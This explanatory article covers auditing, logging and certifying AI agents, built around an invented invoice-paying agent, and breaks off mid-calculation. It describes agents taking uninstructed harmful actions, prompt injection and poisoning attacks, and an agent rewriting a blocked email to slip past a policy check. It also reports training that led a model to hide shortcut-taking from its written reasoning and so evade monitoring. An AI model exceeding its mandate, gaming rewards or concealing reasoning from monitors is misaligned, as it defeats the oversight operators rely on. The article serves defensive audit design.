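# Auditing and certifying AI agents, and removing those that misbehave

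## What an AI agent is made of and who can inspect or stop it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little human review of each step. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text and leaves the reader to decide what to do next. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is done or a person has to decide something. Companies now let agents send messages, change files, run code and move money, so they need ways to check what an agent did, judge beforehand whether to trust it, and shut out one that misbehaves. Several companies usually supply an agent's parts, so anyone's ability to do these things depends on which part they control.

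### The layers of a procurement agent

Suppose a manufacturer receives several hundred supplier invoices a month and sets up an agent that reads each one, matches it to a purchase order and pays the supplier. The manufacturer is the operator, the organisation that starts the agent and gives it its task. The model comes from a model provider, a company that trains models or serves them to others. The model runs inside a harness, which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. Tool suppliers sell the services the agent uses, here a document scanner and the accounting system that holds the orders. A host rents out the machines that run the harness, and a payment service moves the money. Some invoices arrive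 through an online marketplace for suppliers. The marketplace is a platform, a service owned by someone else on which the agent acts through an account.

For example, to process an invoice, the harness combines the operator's instructions with the text of the invoice and sends both to the model. The model returns a tool call (a request to outside software) to look up order 7731. The harness checks the request against its rules and forwards it to the accounting system, then adds the answer to the text and runs the model again. This time the model requests a payment of 4,180 euros. The manufacturer requires a person's approval only above 5,000 euros, so the harness forwards the request to the payment service, which transfers the money.

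The model only outputs proposed actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) explains that the harness determines the conditions under which a proposal has any outside effect. A model that does well on every benchmark can still cause a loss if its harness grants access too broadly.

The payment service accepts the request because it comes with an access token, a long string of characters that a service issues and later accepts as proof of permission. Like a hotel key card, a token gives limited access for a limited time and works for whoever holds it. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts warn that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly. If the manufacturer only halts the agent, the token stays valid until it expires or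 the payment service revokes it (cancels it early).

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes how control of such an agent is divided among the host, the model provider, the tool suppliers and the owner of the application. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to trace an agent to the account behind it, explains that the parties also differ in what they can observe. The table applies both divisions to the manufacturer's agent.

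| Layer | Can see | Can shut off | Out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going into the model and coming out, with time and account | Model calls; the operator's account | The payment itself; the tools; any editing of the text before it arrives |
| Harness | Each proposed tool call and each result | A single tool call, or the whole loop | The inner workings of the model and of outside services |
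| Operator | Its own instructions, orders and bank statements, plus whatever the harness records | The task, the harness and the agent's access to company systems | The model's training; unannounced changes to the model |
| Tool suppliers | Requests to their own tool | Access to that tool | The reason for a request; the agent's other tools |
| Host | Running programs, network connections, unencrypted files | The machines and their network access | Copies of the agent elsewhere; payments already sent |
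| Payment service | Payer, payee, amount, time and token | A transfer, an account or a token | The invoice and the instructions behind the transfer |
| Platform | The account's messages, uploads and orders | The account | Often, the operator behind the account and the model in use |

No single row of the table is enough for an investigation. The model provider holds the text of the invoice and the proposed payment, filed under the manufacturer's account, but cannot see the transfer, while the payment service can see the transfer but not the invoice. Chocron and colleagues give the example of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately looked into odd activity in one of its own evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two inquiries came together.

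The power to stop an agent is also divided. Suspending the model account prevents new proposals but doesn't stop a payment already on its way. Freezing the payment account protects the money, but the agent can still write to suppliers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, said isolating one machine may not contain an agent because it reaches many tools and services.

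Real arrangements often don't divide neatly into the seven rows. A company that sells a finished agent may supply the model, the harness and the host together, in which case the seller holds the record of the agent's steps. An operator may instead run a downloadable model on its own machines, so no outside model provider can keep logs or cut off service. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their tracing method for that reason.

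The manufacturer can switch off its own harness at any time. It has to ask whoever runs the other layers for records or action, and they are obliged to comply only if a contract or law requires it. A supplier to whom the agent keeps sending unwanted messages has no contract with the model provider and may not know which provider to ask. Investigators can still trace such messages through platform records, financial records and legal process. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for single incidents but worry about volume, because each case needs its own inquiry across several companies.

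### Three causes of the same payment

Suppose the agent sends 4,900 euros to a bank account that is not the supplier's. This could have happened in three ways.

An agent that misbehaves may be following its operator's orders. For example, an owner stripping a firm of its assets before bankruptcy could tell the firm's agent to pay a shell company. The agent would be obeying its operator but breaking the payment service's rules. Chocron and colleagues cite a larger case, in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets.

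A prompt injection may have hijacked the agent. In this kind of attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent has to process, such as an email or, here, a forged invoice. It works because the model receives the operator's orders and the invoice together as text and has no certain way to tell which has authority. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors live traffic for them and has outsiders test the defences, but it does not consider these measures a guarantee, even together.

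An agent can also take a harmful action that nobody asked for. The manufacturer told the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, but the supplier's bank details were missing from the file, so the agent took an account number from an old email, although company policy required a confirmed one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a similar example, in which an agent told to keep a system running disables security updates because they force a restart. Human mistakes often contribute. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says Anthropic attributed its own 2026 incidents mainly to failures of the harness and of operations. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

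InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic sorts the risks in much the same way, into user misuse, model misbehaviour and attacks through outside content. Other schemes differ on where prompt injection belongs. Chocron and colleagues classify harm by the operator's intentions, so when an attacker hijacks an honest company's agent, they count the result as unintentional harm, together with actions that nobody instructed. Three US agencies classify it by whether anyone at all gave an instruction, so they group hijacking with harm caused by a dishonest operator.

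*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a voluntary document from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices for handling what it calls "SI control incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, although the document's description of an SI agent would also fit the invoice-paying agent. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A footnote counts prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models as instruction, and another lists unauthorised financial transactions among the possible incidents.

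The payment to the account number from the old email could therefore be a control incident, if it is significant enough, but the payment that a forged invoice triggered could not. The definition also requires the broken rule to be the operator's, so it is not a control incident when an agent obeys its operator but violates the marketplace's terms.

Mitiga's co-founder calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for the companies most likely to be victims. The exclusion is arguably reasonable, because the agencies' document separates incidents that an AI system causes from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information. A hijacking will usually count as a cybersecurity incident under the older federal definition. According to a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review, the decisive question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. That is a sensible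 question, but it is hard to answer on the first day of an incident.

In all three versions of the 4,900-euro payment, the payment service records the same valid token, familiar customer and amount below the approval limit. The Australian-led guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. Because all of this happens under the trusted agent's identity, the logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late.

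Better access to evidence helps investigators explain an agent's misbehaviour, up to a point. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. Possible causes include poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the agent's document store, prompt injection, a model update and a weakness in the checks on tool use. The firm has its logs and prompts. It finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured, so it reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The model provider can examine the model and its training data, and links the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. An outside regulator has only transcripts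 and reported version numbers, and the provider has updated the model before the regulator investigates. The regulator can show that the agent behaved harmfully, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in the material it was reading.

The case is a teaching example, and the procedure has not been tried on a body of real investigations. It does show that the agencies' definition can be awkward to apply. If someone poisoned the training data on purpose, the agencies would probably count the result as instructed, so only the model provider could tell whether a control incident had taken place. Repeating the event may not settle the question either, because a model can respond differently to the same input, and the exact input is usually lost unless somebody logged it. The people who have to stop the payments must normally act before they know the cause.

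### The word "rogue"

Some security specialists would rather not call AI agents "rogue". In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that models have no malice or free will, and that a misbehaving agent is almost always doing what its makers optimised it to do, in a way they didn't foresee. Montel thinks talk of rebellion gives vendors and their customers a scapegoat and distracts regulators from liability for faulty deployments. He would hold the developer responsible for the model's basic safety and the business that deploys it responsible for the permissions it grants. For example, a manufacturer that gave its agent unlimited payment rights would be responsible for the resulting loss.

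The objection is reasonable when a press statement says "the agent went rogue" instead of explaining what happened. It is a weaker argument against having any term, because a payment service deciding whether to block an agent needs a word for the behaviour before anyone has established the fault. Usage also varies, and the Australian-led guidance discusses "rogue agents" mainly as agents that an attacker has compromised. Here, a rogue agent is one that acts outside what its operator or the platform permits, whatever the cause. This definition covers all three versions of the stray payment without implying anything about the software's intentions or which person or company should pay.

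### Checks and tamper-evident records

Four kinds of check are common in this field. An audit uses evidence to compare what an agent did with a stated rule, and ends in a signed opinion. A test gives an agent prepared tasks to see how it behaves, usually before it starts work. Monitoring means watching an agent while it runs, so that someone can step in. A certificate is a statement by a body other than the operator that an agent or its maker met a published standard at a given time. Usage varies; Dehghantanha and Homayoun, for instance, use "auditing" for scrutiny before deployment and "forensics" for the work after an incident.

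An auditor who arrives months later needs assurance that nobody has altered the records. The basic tool is the digital fingerprint, or hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. The same invoice always yields the same string, and changing a single digit of the bank account number yields a completely different one. Cryptographers design the formulas so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. If the manufacturer sends its outside accountant the fingerprint of every invoice on arrival, the accountant can later recompute each one from the stored invoice and check whether they match. This protects the records only if the accountant's copy is kept apart from the invoices, because an employee who could rewrite both an invoice and its only stored fingerprint would leave no sign of the change.

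A digital signature can show who produced a record, which a fingerprint alone cannot. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. Software combines the record's fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the record and the signer's key. If the payment service signs its receipts, the manufacturer cannot change an amount afterwards without the check failing. However, a valid signature does not show that the payment was proper, because the service would also sign the receipt for a hijacked agent's payment. A thief with the private key could also sign anything in the service's name.

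In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case, the provider signs a snapshot of the model and the firm exports its logs with fingerprints and timestamps, but the regulator still cannot confirm which version of the model was running on the day of the transaction. To do so, the regulator would need a verifiable, dated link between the agent's behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this capability model version attestation and list it among the field's unsolved problems.

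## Recording an agent's actions so that they can be checked

The regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case could not reach a conclusion because of what other people had decided to log months earlier. An auditor of the manufacturer's procurement agent would depend on similar decisions. If the harness never records who approved a payment, the auditor may have no reliable way to find out later. The manufacturer therefore has to decide what to log before it starts the agent.

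### What to log, and where

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the actions that matter to an auditor: tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals, and handovers of work between agents. It leaves out the model's internal computations. Each log entry should have separate, labelled fields so that a program can check thousands of entries against a rule, which would be hard if they were written as prose. For the payment of 4,180 euros, a useful entry would give the time, the tool, the payee, the account number, the amount, the result, the harness's decision to allow the call, the employee who set the task, and the model version.

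*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a study of how to build functions such as logging into agent software, proposes writing one log entry before each action and another when the action finishes or fails. If entries were written only on completion, the log would have no trace of a payment request that crashed halfway.

The harness is the obvious place to keep the log because it handles every proposed tool call, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns that checks at this level may miss some of the ways an agent acts. For instance, if the agent writes a small program and runs it, the harness may record the call to run it but not the files the program opens. The operating system can record those files, but it has no information about invoices or approval limits.

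*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on a company's own servers, places a gateway between the agents and all their tools. The gateway logs each call, whether it was allowed or refused, and a trace ID that links related entries. It also stores a fingerprint of each tool's description when somebody approves the tool, so that later changes to the description can be detected. The gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so the manufacturer should still compare its log with the payment service's statement. A transfer that appears on the statement but not in the log would have bypassed the gateway.

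### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues derive a set of conditions from the opinion an auditor has to sign. They write this opinion as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a rule, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. Each of the five parts has its own condition, and each condition has two measures.

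| Condition | Auditor's question | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows | Total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
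| Policy checkability (ν) | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide | Delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | Average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Can the evidence be trusted? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 | Time needed to verify the whole record |

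Suppose an invoice arrives for 6,200 euros, which is above the manufacturer's 5,000-euro limit for unapproved payments. The agent looks up the order and requests the payment, but the harness blocks it because nobody has approved it. A manager approves the payment, the agent requests it again, and it goes through. A log that keeps only successful tool calls records two of the run's four relevant actions, the lookup and the second payment request, so its coverage is 50%. If each entry needs five fields and the log omits the arguments and the result, its fidelity is 60%.

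The same run has three phases: a first attempt, an approval and a retry. The log shows only the first, because nothing marks the later payment request as a retry. Its phase coverage is one third, and the missing phases total two steps. An auditor would see one ordinary payment. Nian and colleagues consider this kind of context one of the most neglected parts of current records. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. Without the intermediate steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the policy. They also point out that a gap in the log is ambiguous, because a missing approval phase could mean that there was no approval or that nobody recorded it. Recording the start and end of each phase explicitly may solve this problem.

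Responsibility for the 6,200-euro payment runs from the payment tool to the agent, then to the employee who set the task. If the log records the tool and the agent but not the employee, the auditor can recover only two of the three links, and the payment does not count as fully attributed.

The paper formally defines a run as "auditable" when seven of the ten measures meet thresholds chosen by the people deploying the agent. The other three (detection delay, average chain length and verification time) describe how much work an audit would take. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and it argues only informally that five conditions are enough. A manufacturer could choose lenient thresholds and two easy rules and then truthfully call its agent auditable, so the label is informative only if the rules and thresholds come with it.

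### One missing field

Checking a rule against a log has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is missing from every step of the run that could have supplied it, because an auditor needs all the required fields to decide the rule. They concede that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from what "required" means, but it has significant practical consequences.

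If a rule requires a person to approve any payment above 5,000 euros before the agent makes it, an auditor checking compliance needs the amount and time of each payment, the approver's name, and the time of approval. Suppose the manufacturer's log is complete except for the approvals, and shows 400 payments in a month, 40 of them above the limit. The auditor can find those 40 payments but can't tell whether any of them complied, even with more detail about the invoices.

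Without the approval field, the auditor also cannot check whether the approver was someone other than the employee who set the task, whether the approval came after the latest change to the supplier's bank details, or whether one manager approved more than the daily maximum. If four of the manufacturer's ten rules, including these, need the approval field, leaving it out reduces the share of rules the auditor can check from 100% to 60%.

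The proposition applies to a rule as a whole, which makes it slightly too strict for a rule with a threshold. The 360 smaller payments comply whether or not anyone logged approvals, so the gap affects only the 40 large ones. An undecidable result isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The managers may have approved all 40 payments, and their emails might prove it, but the auditor would then be relying on material outside the protected log. It takes much less work to have the harness fill in the approval field every time, writing "none" where nobody approved. A program can then identify a 6,200-euro payment marked "none" as a violation.

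### A hash chain and the four levels of integrity

A complete log is of little use if someone can edit it undetected. A hash chain helps reveal edits by giving each entry a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint. Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, whose output is normally written as 64 characters. A simplified version could multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the number in the new entry, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The first entry would use zero as the previous fingerprint.

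| Entry | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up order 7731 | 31 × 0 + 7731 = 7731 | 752 |
| 2 | Requested payment of 4180 euros | 31 × 752 + 4180 = 27492 | 573 |
| 3 | Received payment receipt 2054 | 31 × 573 + 2054 = 19817 | 874 |

If somebody later changes the amount in entry 2 to 4900, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 296, which doesn't match the stored 573. The forger could replace 573 with 296, but then entry 3 should have the fingerprint 263, and the log still has 874. To hide the change, the forger also has to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry.

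Someone with full control of the log can rewrite the chain so that it is consistent from end to end, and only an outsider who had kept the original final fingerprint, 874, would notice. The outside copy also helps detect deletion of the latest entries, since a chain that stops at entry 2 is still valid. No chain can reveal an action that the harness never logged. The toy formula can also give two different amounts the same fingerprint, as 5177 also produces 573, a weakness that SHA-256 avoids.

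*Auditable Agents* ranks the protection of a record on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no fingerprints tie them together.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries, so a change to one breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: digital signatures on entries or batches allow an outsider to verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

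The scale ranks mechanisms but does not account for who operates them. If the manufacturer keeps the log and the signing key on the same server, an administrator could rewrite the chain and sign it again, so it also matters who could have forged the evidence. An append-only log kept by an outside company might be more convincing, although it ranks two levels lower. It also matters when the log is signed. A signature made in June can expose later changes, but it cannot show that the March entries were still intact at signing.

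### How much current agents record

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent software is far from meeting these conditions. Only two of the approaches to agent safety and oversight they reviewed offered any protection against tampering. Their main evidence comes from Agent Audit, a program that examines source code for security flaws without running it. It reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

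The scan looked for security flaws and did not measure whether anyone could audit the six projects. The paper argues that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project could fail to check its inputs and still keep an excellent log. No one has confirmed all 617 findings, either. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the scanner marked 615 of its 680 raw findings as probable false alarms.

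Yu provides more direct evidence, though from a single project. ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 35 tools, had grown to 200 source files in the last version Yu examined. It had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. References to human approval were spread over 17 files, only one of which belonged to the module meant for approvals. The project had a central component for reporting events, but 68 files bypassed it and wrote their own log messages. An auditor would have to piece together the record of an approved payment from several places, in different formats.

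Researchers have also given the subject little attention. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of work on securing programming agents, places only one paper in its category for provenance and auditability. That paper's system learns how an agent normally acts and flags departures from this, so it is closer to monitoring than to record-keeping.

### The cost of logging every call

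Operators might accept poor records if good ones slowed their agents down. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, scans its contents for signs of attack and checks it against the operator's rules. The system then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes the decision to a signed hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. Both delays are small compared with the one to thirty seconds the model itself typically takes to respond.

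Logging probably accounts for very little of this delay. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a similar set of checks built into an operating system, in which writing one hash-chained entry took 0.73 microseconds, less than a thousandth of a millisecond. Aegis probably spends most of the time sending the call to the checking service and scanning it. Yuan and colleagues ran their test on a local installation, so a gateway in a distant data centre would add more delay. Neither measurement includes the cost of storing the logs for years or paying people to read them.

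Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test and raised 6 false alarms on 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, a manufacturer whose agent makes 1,000 calls a month could expect about a dozen false alarms. All six came from legitimate database queries that resembled a known attack, so an operator could prevent many of these alarms by adjusting the rules for one tool.

The perfect score against attacks is less informative than the speed test, which shows that checking and recording every call is fast enough to be practical. Yuan and colleagues selected the 48 attacks from known types and acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, 48 successes out of 48 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The system also can't check or record calls that bypass it, and its records identify the immediate executor of an action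 more reliably than the people and agents further up the chain.

### When the logs are missing

Records often get separated from the work they describe. If an employee pastes an agent's summary into an email to the supplier, nothing in the text shows which agent wrote it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues propose that developers publish a short "Auditability Card" for each system, with one question for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. In their own card for Aegis, they answer the sixth question by stating that Aegis has no built-in recovery.

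Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a partial remedy for the difficulty of telling which agent wrote each part of a shared text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among likely candidates. In their method, each agent uses a secret key to slightly favour some candidates over others. An auditor who holds the keys slides a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks where the best-matching key changes.

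With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that tried to guess from the text alone which agent wrote what scored below 33%. Existing watermarking methods, which also hide a statistical signal in text, scored 74% to 84% when the researchers adapted them to the task, so the improvement over them is modest.

Working out which agent caused a failure is much harder. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, their method, which uses a hidden signal, identified the agent at fault in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the signal. Even on intact transcripts, the success rate was 33% to 54%. An answer that is wrong about three times out of four may suggest where an auditor should look first, but it isn't reliable enough to support a signed opinion.

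The method works only if every agent carried its key from the start. Because the key acts on the model's choice of words, an operator that rents its model would probably need the provider's cooperation. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately forge or erase it. The method also covers only text. It could help show which agent drafted a misleading email to a supplier, but it can't restore a missing approval or repair an altered log.

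*Auditable Agents* bases its case on the code scan, Aegis and this recovery method. The same research group built all three, and the paper acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen its case. The group has not yet audited a working agent from log to verdict, and all the evidence comes from open-source projects.

### Whether written reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Yu's design for an audit trail includes this reasoning. If the procurement agent had written that it found no confirmed bank details and would use the account number from an old email, an auditor would quickly see how the 4,900 euros went to the wrong account.

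But training shapes a model's reasoning just as it shapes the rest of its output. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that Google analysed to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google looked at shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. By the end, someone who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts.

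Features associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common in the model's solutions, so the drop in discussion hid an increase in the behaviour. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change. This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

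There is also evidence that models find it hard to disguise their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a March 2026 study in which researchers gave more than 13 models arbitrary restrictions, such as reasoning about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time in long passages. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's. But in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi concludes from Google's report that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although it then does worse on hard tasks.

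The March study is only partly reassuring because it tested whether models could follow an instruction to change their reasoning, whereas in the run that Google analysed, the change seems to have come from the training itself. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

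An auditor should therefore give more weight to an admission in the agent's reasoning than to the absence of one. If the reasoning mentions an old email, the auditor can look for that email in the agent's input and compare the account numbers. If the reasoning mentions nothing unusual, the auditor still needs to check the payment against the rule. The approval field in particular should come from the system where the manager gave the approval, because a model can write that a manager approved a payment when no manager did.

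### Private data and unexplained decisions

Detailed logs create a privacy problem. The manufacturer's log would contain suppliers' bank details, employees' names and possibly whole emails, and anyone who broke into it would get all of this. An operator that is legally required to keep logs must still follow data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, under which it may collect only the personal data it needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, and storing fingerprints in place of full documents. They say they haven't established which of these methods keep a record good enough for an audit.

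The manufacturer can use the undecidability proposition to choose which fields to log. It can list its rules, work out which fields they require, and leave out the rest. The approval rule requires an amount, two timestamps and an approver, who can be identified by a staff number. It doesn't require the text of the invoice, so the log can hold the invoice's fingerprint while the document stays in a separate store with tighter access. The manufacturer can later delete the document without breaking the chain. Short items such as account numbers need more care, because someone could find the number behind a fingerprint by trying every possibility. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the item before calculating the fingerprint, and to keep that value secret. Removing a field for privacy makes any rule that requires it undecidable, just as forgetting to record the field would.

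An auditor can check whether an agent followed many rules even if nobody can fully explain why its model produced a particular output. For example, the auditor can establish from the amount, the times and the empty approval field that the agent paid 6,200 euros without approval. Auditors of human clerks also compare transactions with rules, and they don't need to know what a clerk was thinking.

The objection is stronger when a rule depends on judgement. *Auditable Agents* deals only with rules that a program can check mechanically. Its example of a rule it can't yet handle is a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. A rule that the procurement agent must treat competing suppliers fairly would be at least as difficult. A good log would show which offers the agent received and which it chose, but a person would still have to decide whether the choice was fair, and two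 competent auditors might disagree.

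## Auditing a recorded decision and choosing the auditor

The manufacturer now asks its internal audit team to audit the 400 payments its agent made in March. One of them is the 4,900 euros that went to an account number from an old email, and nobody has noticed it yet. Company policy allows payments only to confirmed accounts, so a competent audit should find it. To save time, the team has a second AI agent check the payments against the model provider's logs. This agent is built on the same family of models as the first.

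Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, set out a seven-step procedure for such audits and apply it to an invented procurement agent much like this one. They argue that an auditor can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so an audit report should grade the auditor's independence instead of declaring it.

### The seven steps

1. Inventory. The auditor lists the agent's identities, tools, credentials and memory and the systems it acts on, and does the same for any AI agent that helps with the audit. If the list omitted the agent's access to the company mailbox, the auditor might never learn where the account number came from.
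2. Control. The auditor records who set up, pays for, hosts and can give orders to each party, using contracts and payment records. In this case, the audit team reports to the finance director, who is also in charge of the agent.
3. Shared components. The auditor compares the models, tools, safety filters and hosting of the two agents. The comparison has to cover what actually ran in March, because a declared component may not have worked as described. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety package that had silently failed to load most of its rules.
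4. Evidence. For every record that the opinion will rely on, the auditor notes its origin, who could have altered it and what it covers. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test system with a strict version of this step, which takes evidence only from channels the agents cannot manipulate and disregards what they report about themselves.
5. Probing. The auditor gives the agent prepared cases, such as an invoice from a supplier with no confirmed bank details, and records what it does.
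6. Decision. A named person weighs the evidence and either signs an opinion or refuses to.
7. Report. The auditor publishes the opinion together with the independence grades. If anyone has measured the auditor's detection rate, the report gives it alongside the false-alarm rate, since an auditor could catch every bad payment by flagging all 400.

Once the evidence is in place, the auditor only has to compare the account number in the log for the 4,900-euro payment with the supplier file as it stood on the day of the payment. The file contained no confirmed account, so the payment broke the rule. An outsider should be able to repeat that comparison. Ghanem and Al-Bander specify what a third party could verify at each step.

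### Three grades of independence

The second, third and fourth steps each produce a grade from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls and pays the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools, filters and hosting | Anyone, including the agent, because the evidence is its own account |
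| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Some tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The operator, the host or the model provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the operator hires and pays | At most a cloud host; the model family, vendor and tools differ | A provider that fabricates records before anyone signs and logs them |
| 3 | An outside party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component; the auditor also has separate access to the data | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware that vouches for the records |

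The evidence grades depend on who could have altered a record, unlike the four integrity levels for logs described earlier. Grade 3 requires remote attestation, in which the hardware an agent runs on proves which code produced a record. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cap the grade for shared components at 1 if a vendor won't disclose what its product runs on.

The manufacturer's audit scores 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence. Its overall grade is the lowest of the three, 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest score because somebody who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs only one weakness. For example, if the auditor ran the same model as the agent, a forged invoice that fooled one would probably fool the other, even if the auditor was appointed by a regulator and had full legal powers.

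### Why a second AI of the same family adds little

Suppose an agent and an auditing agent each miss 10% of faulty invoices. Out of 1,000 faulty invoices, the agent misses 100, and the audit is useful only if it catches some of these. If the auditor's misses are unrelated to the agent's, the audit catches 90 of the 100.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that when both agents belong to the same family, 90% of their misses have a common cause, such as a hidden instruction that works on every model in the family. Of every 100 faults that the agent missed, the auditor therefore also misses 90. The agent missed the other 10 for reasons of its own, and the auditor has only about a 1% chance of missing each of those, so it catches about 9.9. The audit team then has to report what it found, possibly to the people responsible. Ghanem and Al-Bander put the chance that an internal team does so at 0.6. Under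 these assumptions, the audit would lead to reports of about 6 of every 100 faults that the agent missed (0.6 × 9.9 ≈ 5.9).

The general formula for two reviewers with the same miss rate *p* is:

Probability that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

*r* is the correlation between the reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same things. In the example *r* is about 0.89, so 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.09, or about 9%, of faulty invoices get past both reviewers. If *r* were 1, 10% would get past both, the same share that the agent misses alone.

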